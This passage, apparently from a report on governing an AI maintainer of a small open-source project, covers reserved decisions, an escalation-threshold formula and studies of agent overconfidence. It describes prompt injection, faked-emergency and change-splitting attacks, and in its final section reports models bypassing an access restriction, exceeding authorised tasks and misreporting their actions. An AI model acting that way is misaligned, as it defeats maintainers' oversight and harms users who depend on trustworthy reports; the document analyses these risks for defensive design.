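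| Disclosing an embargoed report | Can't be undone | The security team, after consulting the reporter | It knows who is at risk and whether a fix is ready |
| Changing the licence | Legal authority; the project's purpose | The copyright holders, then a vote | Maintainers can't relicense other people's code on their own |
| Adding a maintainer or granting access | Community authority; judges a person | A vote | Everyone will depend on the new person |
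| Banning someone or ruling on their conduct | Judges a person | The conduct team, or two uninvolved maintainers | The person needs a fair hearing and someone to appeal to |
| Making a breaking change | Reaches many users; the project's purpose | The code's owner and a second maintainer, or a vote if it is major | Users will have to rewrite working code |
| Accepting a new feature | The project's purpose | Any maintainer who knows the plans | The project will have to support it for years |
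| Adding a dependency | Reaches many users; legal authority | The code's owner | Someone must check the need, the licence and the publisher |
| Changing a build or release script | Reaches many users; may alter the agent's limits | Two maintainers | One line can affect every later release |
| Making a public statement for the project | Can't be undone; community authority | Any maintainer for facts, a vote for commitments | Readers will treat it as the project's position |
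| Changing the agent's instructions, permissions or required checks | Changes the agent's own limits | Two maintainers | An error affects every later decision |

Contributors to many projects keep the copyright in their code, so before changing the licence, the maintainers may have to find people who left years ago and ask for their consent. An agent can list the contributors and draft the letters, but it can't consent on their behalf.

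Updates to an existing dependency come from publishers the project already trusts, so an escalation threshold can cover them. A new dependency lets another group of publishers put code into users' programs. It also has its own licence, and the Apache Software Foundation requires everything in a release to be suitably licensed. Removing an unsuitable library is much harder once other code relies on it.

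The nearest precedent for breaking changes is again Apache Cassandra, where a major proposal passes only if it receives three binding votes and no veto in a 72-hour vote. Members can make minor amendments to a proposal by lazy consensus.

A lack of objections is a weaker basis for granting access when an agent handles the process. WordPress has people seeking access to its AI team's repositories ask in a public channel, so that everyone can see the leaders' approval. Undated bylaws for Apache Ant let the committee admit a committer by lazy consensus but required a unanimous vote to remove one. Under lazy consensus, an agent could post a nomination, wait out the objection period and grant the access without any person having acted. A project with an AI maintainer should require explicit votes both to admit committers and to remove them.

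A conduct complaint may concern a maintainer, so the project should name a second recipient in advance. Otherwise, the agent could send the complaint to the person it is about. The agent can still hide obvious spam, since a maintainer can restore a message hidden by mistake.

Small projects can't copy Apache's three-vote minimum. Larkspur has only three volunteers, so all of them would have to vote, and releases would stop whenever one was on holiday. Requiring two votes would work. A sole maintainer has to approve everything on the list alone, and might look for a second person to help approve at least the releases.

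### Two small edits

Suppose someone proposes a one-line change that makes Larkspur's release script collect files from a different folder. The tests pass because they never run the script. If the new folder contains a malicious file, the next release will deliver it to every user. Volunteers who read only the library's source code won't see it. The Apache Software Foundation considers generated files infeasible to inspect by hand, so it expects members to build the package themselves.

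Two maintainers should approve the edit, even if the line is only a comment. An exception for harmless lines would require the agent to decide which lines are harmless. An attacker would also know what to make a malicious line look like.

GitHub's tool for running agents on repositories prevents agents from submitting changes to some sensitive files unless the project permits it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists dependency files, agents' instruction files, the file that names required reviewers, and any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. A script at scripts/release.sh matches none of these patterns, so Larkspur would have to protect it separately. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the same tool can merge pull requests and publish content automatically if a project sets it up to do so.

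The second edit adds a sentence to Larkspur's instruction file, AGENTS.md, telling the agent to treat one contributor's pull requests as already reviewed. No test will fail, but the contributor can then avoid review. Two maintainers should approve this edit too. GitHub's protection covers only changes that the agent writes, so the project also needs a rule for merging outsiders' edits to the file.

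GitHub protects README.md and CONTRIBUTING.md as well, because agents often load them as background. Extending this reasoning to everything an agent reads, including bug reports and code comments, would require humans to approve every change. A practical boundary is to require human approval for changes to the files that the agent loads as instructions at the start of each session. If Larkspur's agent loads the README this way, even a typo fix there needs a person's approval. Larkspur could avoid this by keeping the instructions in a separate file and having the agent treat the README like any other text.

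### Closing a newcomer's pull request

A maintainer can reopen a closed pull request with one click, but by then the contributor may have left. Newcomers are especially likely to take a refusal personally because they have no earlier dealings with the project. Magpie requires projects to evaluate four signals, including the retention of first-time contributors, before they turn on automatic merging.

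A person can't approve every closure in a project as busy as OpenClaw, so the need for approval should depend on the reason for closing. If the main branch already contains the change, the agent can link to the earlier commit and close the pull request, since the author can check the claim. If the agent assesses the work as poor or unwanted and it is the author's first pull request, the closure should need a maintainer's approval. While waiting for a decision, the agent can leave the pull request open and ask the author specific questions.

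ClawSweeper gives extra protection to maintainers' own items, but maintainers can object to a wrong closure more easily than anyone else. A newcomer may not know they can object. It is unclear how many newcomers an automated refusal drives away. A maintainer's curt refusal may drive away just as many, though a human at least knows when a few kind words would help.

### A flaw under attack while everyone sleeps

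At 2 a.m., attackers begin exploiting a flaw in Larkspur. The AI maintainer has a fix that passes every test, but all three volunteer maintainers are asleep. Waiting for them will leave more users harmed, but publishing a fix that turns out to be faulty may break every program that updates.

An emergency power would also be an obvious target. An attacker could wait until the maintainers were asleep, then report an attack in progress and attach a "fix" containing malicious code. The agent would have to judge under pressure whether the emergency was real, using evidence the attacker had supplied.

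Existing emergency rules speed up human approval but still require it. The Apache Software Foundation lets a project shorten the 72-hour vote on a release that fixes a publicly known or easily exploited flaw. The release still needs three votes, the email calling the vote must explain the urgency, and the project must report the shortened vote to the foundation's board later. For flaws as serious as the one found in the Log4j logging library in 2021, the foundation suggests preparing and voting in private first, so that the public vote can be short. WordPress advises maintainers not to merge their own significant changes without review except in urgent situations, when a maintainer can merge them alone.

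Larkspur's agent should therefore not publish the fix, but it can do a lot before anyone wakes up. It can

- phone all three volunteers, and keep calling until one answers;
- stop its own merges and hold any scheduled release;
- prepare and test the fix in a private copy of the code;
- draft the release notes and the announcement.

Larkspur would need a human's approval even to return to the previous version. This decision is the best candidate for an exception, since humans have already approved that code and an attacker could not use it to add anything new. But the latest version may fix older flaws, and an attacker could fake an emergency to bring them back.

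Waiting does harm some users, because attackers keep going until the first volunteer wakes up, perhaps six hours later. Publishing overnight would mainly have protected people whose systems install updates automatically, though a popular library can have many of them. Larkspur can shorten the wait by giving release rights to a trusted person in another time zone. The Apache Software Foundation has a Security Team that takes formal steps when a project doesn't handle its reports, and acts faster when the risk to users is greater. An independent project has nobody above it, so it needs to arrange its own backup before an attack.

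### The case against a long list

Every decision on the list adds approval requests, which increases the risk that people approve them by reflex. WordPress tells its maintainers to avoid becoming a bottleneck, but its instructions name only two people to include in each release because they have approval access. If both are away, a finished release may have to wait.

A list of decisions reserved for humans probably leaves out most routine work, such as labels, duplicate reports, formatting fixes and small updates, but this depends on how often each listed decision comes up. A project may change its licence once or never, so reserving that decision adds almost no work. If Larkspur reserved every edit to its dependency file, its volunteers would have to approve each routine update as well as the occasional new library. Reserving workflow approvals alone would have required a person for nearly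 a third of the actions in Jarek's day at Apache Airflow.

A project should therefore estimate how many approval requests a list would create before adopting it. Larkspur's agent handles five items a day, or about 150 a month. Suppose these include one release, two security reports, six new features, three proposals for a new dependency or a breaking change, and two edits to scripts or instructions. The volunteers would have to approve 14 items, or about 9%. These figures are invented, but a project can count its own items from the last few months.

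New features make up the largest group in this example, and they could overwhelm the maintainers of a busier project. If new features no longer needed human approval, the agent could decide what the project is for. The maintainers could instead publish a list of features they don't want, so that contributors send fewer of them and the remaining decisions take less time. Apache can ask its voters to download, compile and test each release because releases are infrequent. A maintainer with 14 requests a day could not give each one that much attention.

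## How can a threshold be set for the remaining decisions?

At Larkspur, 14 of the 150 items that arrive each month are reserved decisions. For the other 136, the agent should ask a human when the harm a review would prevent, on average, outweighs the burden of doing it. A short formula turns this rule into an escalation threshold.

### Comparing two costs

The formula uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong;
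- L is the loss if a wrong action goes through;
- r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches;
- c is the cost of a review, including the delay it causes.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the project pays c every time, and the mistakes that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − r)L on average. Asking is cheaper when

c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to prL > c.

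The review prevents harm equal to prL. The agent should ask when prL is greater than c, or equivalently when p is above the threshold p* = c/(rL).

Suppose a review for Larkspur counts as 0.25 hours, with ten minutes for reading and five for the delay, and catches 60% of mistakes. The table gives the thresholds for three actions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Threshold (p*) |
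|---|---|---|
| Correcting a sentence in the documentation | 0.5 hours | About 83% |
| Changing the parser | 200 hours | About 0.2%, or 1 in 480 |
| Publishing a release | 20,000 hours | About 0.002%, or 1 in 48,000 |

The change here makes the parser faster without altering what it accepts, so it isn't a new feature and the volunteers haven't reserved the decision for themselves. The 200 hours lost if it is faulty are 10 hours for the volunteers to trace and repair the fault, plus an hour for each of 190 users whose files stop loading. A faulty release could take an hour from each of 20,000 users.

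The threshold for documentation fixes is as high as 83% because checking a fix takes half as long as correcting a bad one. An agent that got four fixes in five wrong could therefore act without review, but it wouldn't be worth running. The formula compares only acting with asking, so the project must decide separately whether an action is worth taking at all. If the parser change has a 5% chance of a serious fault, the expected loss is still about 4 hours after a review (5% × 40% × 200). The volunteers should turn the change down unless the faster parser saves users more than that.

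The threshold also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. If tired volunteers caught only 10% of mistakes, the parser threshold would rise from about 0.2% to 1.25%, and the agent would ask less often, because a review that catches little isn't worth much time. But the parser change would be no safer than before, so the project should improve its reviews or stop delegating such changes before it accepts the higher threshold.

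### Chow's reject rule and learning to defer

The formula comes from research on pattern recognition, in which programs sort inputs into categories. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when such a program should decline to answer. Mozannar and Sontag summarise it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If declining carries a constant penalty c and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for other kinds of loss, which is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least c.

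Chow's rule is the special case in which r equals 1, so p* is c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They define the human's answer as correct, so an agent should act only if its chance of being wrong is at most the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, that limit is 25%.

Because real reviewers make mistakes, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a program learns when to hand over a case based on how well the human would handle it. The paper gives the example of a program that often fails to recognise a rare form of skin cancer. The program should ordinarily pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising the disease, it should answer despite its low confidence. The method also allows for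 a human who has information that the program lacks, which at Larkspur might be a volunteer's memory of a private conversation.

Mozannar and Sontag show that when asking carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the program should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Their expert makes a new decision, whereas a code reviewer usually checks one that the agent has already proposed, and this changes the threshold. If a human makes a new decision and is wrong with probability h, the agent should ask when p is greater than h + c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a junior AI agent that can hand its work to a senior one, with an extra term for the effort saved by handing over early.

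When a maintainer makes a fresh decision, the threshold can't fall below the maintainer's error rate, however large the loss. If a maintainer misjudges 5% of possible duplicates and the agent misjudges 4%, the agent shouldn't ask about them unless the maintainer knows something relevant to the particular report. When a maintainer checks the agent's proposed merge, a faulty change gets through only if both make a mistake. The original formula fits that case, and asking can be worthwhile even if the maintainer makes more mistakes than the agent.

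### Chances too small to estimate

Nobody can show that a release has less than a 0.002% chance of being faulty. At that rate, a project with monthly releases would average one faulty release about every 4,000 years.

A calculation that gives such a small chance is also likely to be less reliable than its result suggests. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

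The same problem would affect Larkspur. Suppose the agent calculates that the next release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, which is below the threshold. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, such as a test suite that never ran, which would raise the chance of a faulty release to 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.011%, more than five times the threshold. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to estimate that people who assess risks make one mistake per thousand simple calculations, so the agent would have to be unusually reliable to justify publishing alone.

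The project doesn't need the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. Any believable estimate for a release is above 0.002%, so the agent would always have to ask. The volunteers can therefore reserve all releases for themselves and skip the calculation. For an ordinary wording fix, any believable estimate is below 83%, so the agent can act and record what it did.

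For actions between these extremes, the loss may be easier to estimate than the chance of a fault. Larkspur's volunteers can more easily tell whether a fault would waste a morning or a month than whether its chance is 0.1% or 0.3%. By the same formula, the agent should ask when L is greater than c/(rp). *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of code changes at Amazon's Prime Video have historically caused incidents. If Larkspur's changes were faulty as often, the agent should ask whenever a fault would cost more than about 8 hours. Larkspur would need its own rate, though, because it is a small library rather than a video service.

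Small errors in p matter most when the threshold is low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an agent's estimates shifts its threshold by the same amount. An agent that underestimated every risk by one percentage point would leave a parser change unreviewed unless the real chance of a fault was at least 1.2%, six times the intended limit. For the documentation fix, the same bias would make almost no difference. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. Larkspur could likewise set a stricter limit for risk classes where the agent's estimates are poor.

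### Signs of risk that software can measure

An agent can't observe p or L, but software can measure features of a change that tend to vary with them. The table lists some of these proxies.

| Stand-in | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Mostly L, because more users depend on some files than on others | A documentation file may contain an installation command |
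| Size of the change | p, and how long a review takes | One line can redirect a release |
| Test coverage of the affected code | p, because good tests would expose a fault | The same change may weaken the tests |
| Disagreement between reviewers | p, because at least one of them is wrong | Reviewers that use the same AI model may share a mistake and agree |
| Novelty of the change or its author | p, because nobody has seen how similar work turned out | An attacker may use a regular contributor's stolen account |
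| Outsiders' text in the agent's input | p, because the text may contain hidden instructions | Almost every bug report contains such text |

Researchers who predict defects have used similar measures for years. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) lists the standard ones, including the number of lines added and deleted, the number of developers who have worked on the files, the time since the last change, and how much the author has worked on that part of the program.

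These measures help but leave many faults undetected. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* tested prediction models on six open-source and five commercial projects. On average, the models identified 64% of the changes that introduced defects. Reviewers guided by the models could find 35% of those changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, which is better than choosing at random.

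Meta's early models had a similar limit. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) trained them on past changes that had caused severe faults for users. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes caught 18.7% of severe faults, and holding back half caught 84.6%. Models based on language models caught 1.4 times as many faults at 5%, but only 1.05 times as many at 50%.

The Prime Video model did better on recorded data from 2024. It caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky, though the team had not yet tried it on live events. Suppose these rates held for 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. The model would miss about 11 faulty changes and clear roughly 957 changes in total, so about 1.1% of the cleared changes would be faulty. That is five times Larkspur's threshold for the parser. A model that is good at picking out risky changes may therefore still miss too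 many to let an agent merge the rest without review.

Review time, the main part of c, is also hard to predict. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that larger pull requests from AI agents tend to attract more comments and reviews. But in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues could explain only a modest part of the variation in comments and merge times from what is known at submission. They suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits play a major role, and recommend that projects treat such predictions only as advice. Larkspur would probably do as well by timing a few dozen reviews and using the average for each risk class.

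Outsiders' text differs from the other signs because its author can choose it to mislead the agent. A stranger can describe a malicious change as a routine fix, or hide instructions in a bug report, an attack called prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* says an agent should not operate without supervision if, in one session, it can do all of the following:

- process untrustworthy input;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
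- change things or communicate externally.

An agent that merges strangers' pull requests with GitHub's write role meets all these conditions, since the role also lets it change stored secrets. Under Meta's rule, the agent needs a human's approval or another reliable check, however low its estimate of p. If it only suggested labels and had no access to secrets or private reports, it could read strangers' text with much less danger. A project can therefore use one session to read public reports and another to merge updates from known sources, so that a human doesn't have to check every item containing a stranger's words.

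### Checklists and weighted scores

A project can combine these signs in a checklist and have the agent escalate if any check fails. Or it can assign points to each sign and have the agent escalate when the total reaches a limit.

A score can hide one serious problem among several reassuring signs. Suppose Larkspur gives 3 points for a change to the parser, 2 for more than 200 changed lines, 2 for weak tests and 2 for a new author, and hands over any change that scores 4 or more. A newcomer's edit that adds malicious code to the installation command gets only 2 points, so it goes through without human review. A checklist can stop it with a single entry for changes to commands that users will run. Larkspur could instead give such changes 4 points, but then that entry would work like a checklist item.

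But a checklist misses signs that are only slightly worrying. A change might be just under the size limit, come from a fairly new contributor, and touch code with mediocre tests. It would pass every check, even though the combination deserves a look. A long checklist also causes many needless escalations. If each of ten independent checks fails for 5% of harmless changes, the agent will escalate about 40% of harmless changes.

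Meta combines the two methods in RADAR, which reviews and merges low-risk changes to the company's code. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), most AI-written changes must pass fixed exclusions, a machine-learned risk score and a review by a language model. The language model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human, so a good risk score can't make up for a failed check.

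The limit on the risk score depends on where the change came from. In one part of the company, AI-written changes must normally rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for approved types of task with a good record. A change by a person must by default be among the safest 5% to go in before a human reviews it. These percentages limit how many changes qualify but don't measure how dangerous they are. If AI tools made every change worse, the safest half would still qualify, whereas a threshold on the chance of a fault, such as Larkspur's 0.2%, would send more changes to humans.

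By the time of the study, RADAR had merged 331,720 changes. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. This is encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if skipping human review made each one somewhat riskier. Adams and colleagues also report that safety stayed stable after Meta widened one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. They didn't test that comparison statistically, and they acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

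RADAR also excludes open-source code, which Meta counts among the areas that need human judgement. A small open-source project has less data than Meta, and may have recorded too few harmful merges to set reliable weights. It should probably use a short checklist to decide when the agent must ask, and a rough score only to decide which request a human reads first.

### When there isn't time to review everything

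The formula may call for more reviews than the volunteers can do. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied how to divide a fixed amount of human effort, using eye photographs that doctors check for a complication of diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, compared with 4% for an algorithm that handled every case. Splitting the cases between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so the doctors could concentrate on the others.

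Raghu and colleagues rank cases by how far human effort would reduce the expected error. Reviews differ in length, so a project should rank requests by the harm prevented per hour of review, prL/c. Suppose Larkspur's volunteers have one hour left for these five requests after the reserved decisions. The figures are again illustrative, with r at 0.6 and c including only review time.

| Request | p | L | Harm prevented | Review time | Harm prevented per hour |
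|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date library update | 3% | 40 hours | 0.72 hours | 0.25 hours | 2.9 |
| Closing an old bug report | 10% | 8 hours | 0.48 hours | 0.25 hours | 1.9 |
| New wording for an error message | 5% | 15 hours | 0.45 hours | 0.25 hours | 1.8 |
| Fix to the logging code | 4% | 15 hours | 0.36 hours | 0.25 hours | 1.4 |
| Faster parser | 1% | 200 hours | 1.2 hours | 1 hour | 1.2 |

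Every request passes the basic test, because reviewing it would prevent more hours of harm than the review takes. Reviewing the parser change would prevent the most harm of any one review, but it would take the whole hour. The four shorter reviews fit into the same hour and together prevent about 2 hours of harm.

The parser change should then wait. In the eye study, every patient needed a diagnosis, so the algorithm diagnosed any patients the doctors didn't. But a software project can leave a change unmerged, although this delays it.

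That delay grows with the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of asking an expert depend on how busy the experts are. This is more realistic than a fixed cost, but putting the current delay directly into the formula would be dangerous. A longer queue would raise c and therefore p*, so the agent would ask less often just when the volunteers were busiest. An attacker could flood the project with plausible requests until a malicious change fell below the threshold. Larkspur should let the queue change the order of its reviews but keep the threshold fixed until a person decides to change it.

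Maintainers can also run short of time in some weeks even when the monthly average is manageable. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a maximum number of cases per period, because experts may be overloaded on some days even if the month's work is balanced. If six of Larkspur's 14 reserved decisions arrive in one week while a volunteer is away, the maintainers may have no time for anything else that week.

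### Many small changes

Splitting a change into parts can keep every part below the threshold. Say the agent rebuilds Larkspur's parser through twenty small pull requests, each with a 0.15% chance of causing a 200-hour loss. Each is below the threshold of about 0.2%, so the agent never asks the maintainers. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty causes such a loss is 1 − 0.9985^20, or about 3%.

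Twenty separate reviews would take 5 hours and prevent about 3.6 hours of harm, so they wouldn't be worthwhile. A single review of all the changes together could prevent about the same amount of harm, and would be worthwhile if it took less than 3.6 hours. A reviewer may tire during a long change and catch a smaller share of its mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

The agent can keep a running total of preventable harm to decide when to ask for a shared review. Each of these changes adds 0.18 hours (0.15% × 0.6 × 200). If a shared review takes an hour, it is worth doing after six changes, when the total passes one hour. The volunteers should do it before the next release, while most users still have the old parser. The project should track the total by purpose and affected files, so that neither the agent nor an outsider can reset it by opening another pull request or using another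 account.

The 3% could be too high or too low. If all twenty changes rely on the same assumption, they may fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one failure. But two changes can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. One pull request might let Larkspur read extra settings from a second file, and another might move that file to a folder where anyone can write. A reviewer who sees both has a better chance of noticing that a stranger could now control the settings.

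A large number of unrelated changes creates a similar problem. For each type of AI task, Meta caps RADAR's automatic merges at between 10 and 2,000 a day. If each merge had a 0.15% chance of a fault, 2,000 merges would produce an average of three faults a day. A low cap gives humans time to notice a problem before the agent repeats it.

### Losses that the formula leaves out

Every term in the formula must be in the same unit, and companies usually choose money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, priced a review as the time it took multiplied by the reviewer's hourly pay. It priced a missed error as the business a company would lose when customers left. A volunteer project doesn't pay its reviewers or lose income when people stop using its free library, so neither method gives it an obvious figure.

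Counting in hours avoids that problem but doesn't settle whose hours count. If Larkspur's volunteers counted only the 10 hours they would spend repairing the parser, the threshold would rise from about 0.2% to about 4%, and the agent could merge changes twenty times as risky without asking. Users, who had no part in choosing the threshold, would bear most of the resulting harm. Adding up hours also treats one hour lost by each of 200 people as equal to 200 hours lost by one person, who may have been relying on Larkspur to keep a small business running.

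Some losses can't sensibly be measured in hours, such as a newcomer giving up on open source after an agent rejects their work, or a private report becoming public. The volunteers could enter a very large L for these cases, but the result would only reflect their guess. Reserving these decisions for humans is more honest and easier to enforce.

When a loss is merely uncertain, the volunteers can calculate the threshold from a low and a high estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the costs of errors are usually unknown in practice. If a mistake in the logging code could lose the project 2 to 50 hours, the threshold is between about 21% and 0.8%. A change with a 3% chance of a fault falls between those limits, so the agent should ask. If it was wrong to ask, the project loses a quarter of an hour.

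A project may also want to treat an agent's unreviewed mistakes as worse than mistakes a human failed to catch. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by putting a weight on automated errors, because these may be harder to find and correct, or because people may prefer a human decision. If Larkspur counted the agent's unreviewed mistakes double, its parser threshold would fall from about 0.2% to 0.08%. The volunteers should choose the weight themselves and publish it with their estimates of L, so that a company that depends on the parser can object that 200 hours is far too low.

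## Can the agent be relied on to notice when it should ask?

An agent's own doubts are a useful extra reason to ask a human, but they are too unreliable to be the only one. An agent can fail to ask because

- it overestimates its chance of being right;
- it has a rule or an instruction to stop, and acts anyway;
- someone else's text, in an issue or a pull request, changes its judgement.

Better risk estimates would solve only part of the problem. An agent may correctly judge that a merge is dangerous and still carry it out, and an attacker can feed false evidence even to an agent that weighs evidence well.

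### How well agents predict their own success

The threshold formula uses p, the chance that an action is wrong, and the obvious way to estimate p is to ask the agent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such estimates are in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave agents built on three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change about four files on average. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

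| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

For Larkspur's parser changes, a gap of even one point would be too large.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all the methods in the study, agents estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of failed attempts, but a chance below 30% for only 11% of successful ones. Telling the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the change was correct, reduced the share of failed attempts it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per change instead of $0.23, which many projects could afford. But a project that merged everything rated 70% or higher would still have merged almost half of the faulty changes.

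A project could correct for overconfidence by comparing the agent's past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, such a correction cut the average gap between estimate and result from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction doesn't help the agent tell good changes from bad ones. Given one of each, the agent rated the good one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The corrected estimates would therefore mostly be close to 35%, and the agent would have to ask about nearly everything.

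Agents estimated the odds of success slightly better before anyone had written the code, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible-looking solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change draws attention away from how hard the task was.

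Doubts that appeared during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt successful attempts as readily as failing ones.

Second opinions from other companies' models may not help much either. On 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. An agent still has good reason to ask a human when AI reviewers disagree, but it shouldn't skip asking just because they agree.

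These tasks were hard, and newer models have since replaced all three. The gap would probably be smaller on routine updates that nearly always work. But *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence. It compared three methods of getting agents to state their confidence, and all of them gave figures above the actual success rate. The paper concludes that the figures can rank tasks but can't serve as probabilities without correction. Larkspur could therefore use them to choose which request a volunteer reads first, but not to decide whether to send one.

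Researchers are also trying methods that don't rely on self-reports. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from the model's internal activity when it chooses an action. A project that rents a commercial model usually can't see that activity.

### How often agents ask

Agents ask more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of completed turns, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to seek approval before an action.

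Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Some of the stops may also come from product features such as a planning mode. In addition, the company relied on Claude itself to classify the sessions.

Complexity is also the wrong criterion for an AI maintainer to use when deciding whether to ask. The one-line edit to Larkspur's release script and the sentence in AGENTS.md that exempts a contributor from review are both simple, so an agent that asked twice as often about complex work might never mention either.

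When tested on tasks with missing information, agents tend to ask too few questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which let the model decide whether to ask "often miss necessary questions". Its own method keeps only questions whose answers would change what the code does. On a benchmark with four coding agents, this method best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones. With the same underlying model, it also asked more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands.

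Telling an agent to ask more doesn't solve the problem. In the programming tasks that *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied, results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked users more questions, some of which the users couldn't answer.

These studies mainly measure whether an agent finds out what its user wants. Escalation also depends on whether the agent has the authority to act, which clear instructions don't settle. A contributor can explain exactly how the parser should treat a trailing comma, but the decision still belongs to the human maintainers.

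### When an agent acts against a rule

In 2026, agents overstepped limits in several well-documented cases. None of these agents was an AI maintainer, and someone had clearly told the agent to stop in only some of the cases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest breach of an instruction. The company was using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, to test a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It bypassed a restriction on outside access and opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record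 entries cite it.

The text that competed with OpenAI's instruction was a harmless guide for contributors, like those an AI maintainer reads all the time in open-source repositories. Larkspur's guide might ask everyone to discuss bugs in the public issue tracker, while the volunteers have told their agent never to mention security there. The agent would need to know which instruction takes priority.

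OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the new model to remember them better and added a separate monitor that can pause a run and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole run, not just single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. A small project could reduce the memory problem more simply by starting a new session for each item in the queue.

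In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in internal tests to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests, it also misreported what it had done. The published reports don't give the frequency of either problem.

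Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to balance staying within limits with pushing through obstacles. Escalation involves the same difficulty, because training that discourages an agent from giving up may also discourage it from stopping to ask. A separate problem for "act and record" is that if the agent writes an inaccurate record, the volunteers may never find the action they need to undo.

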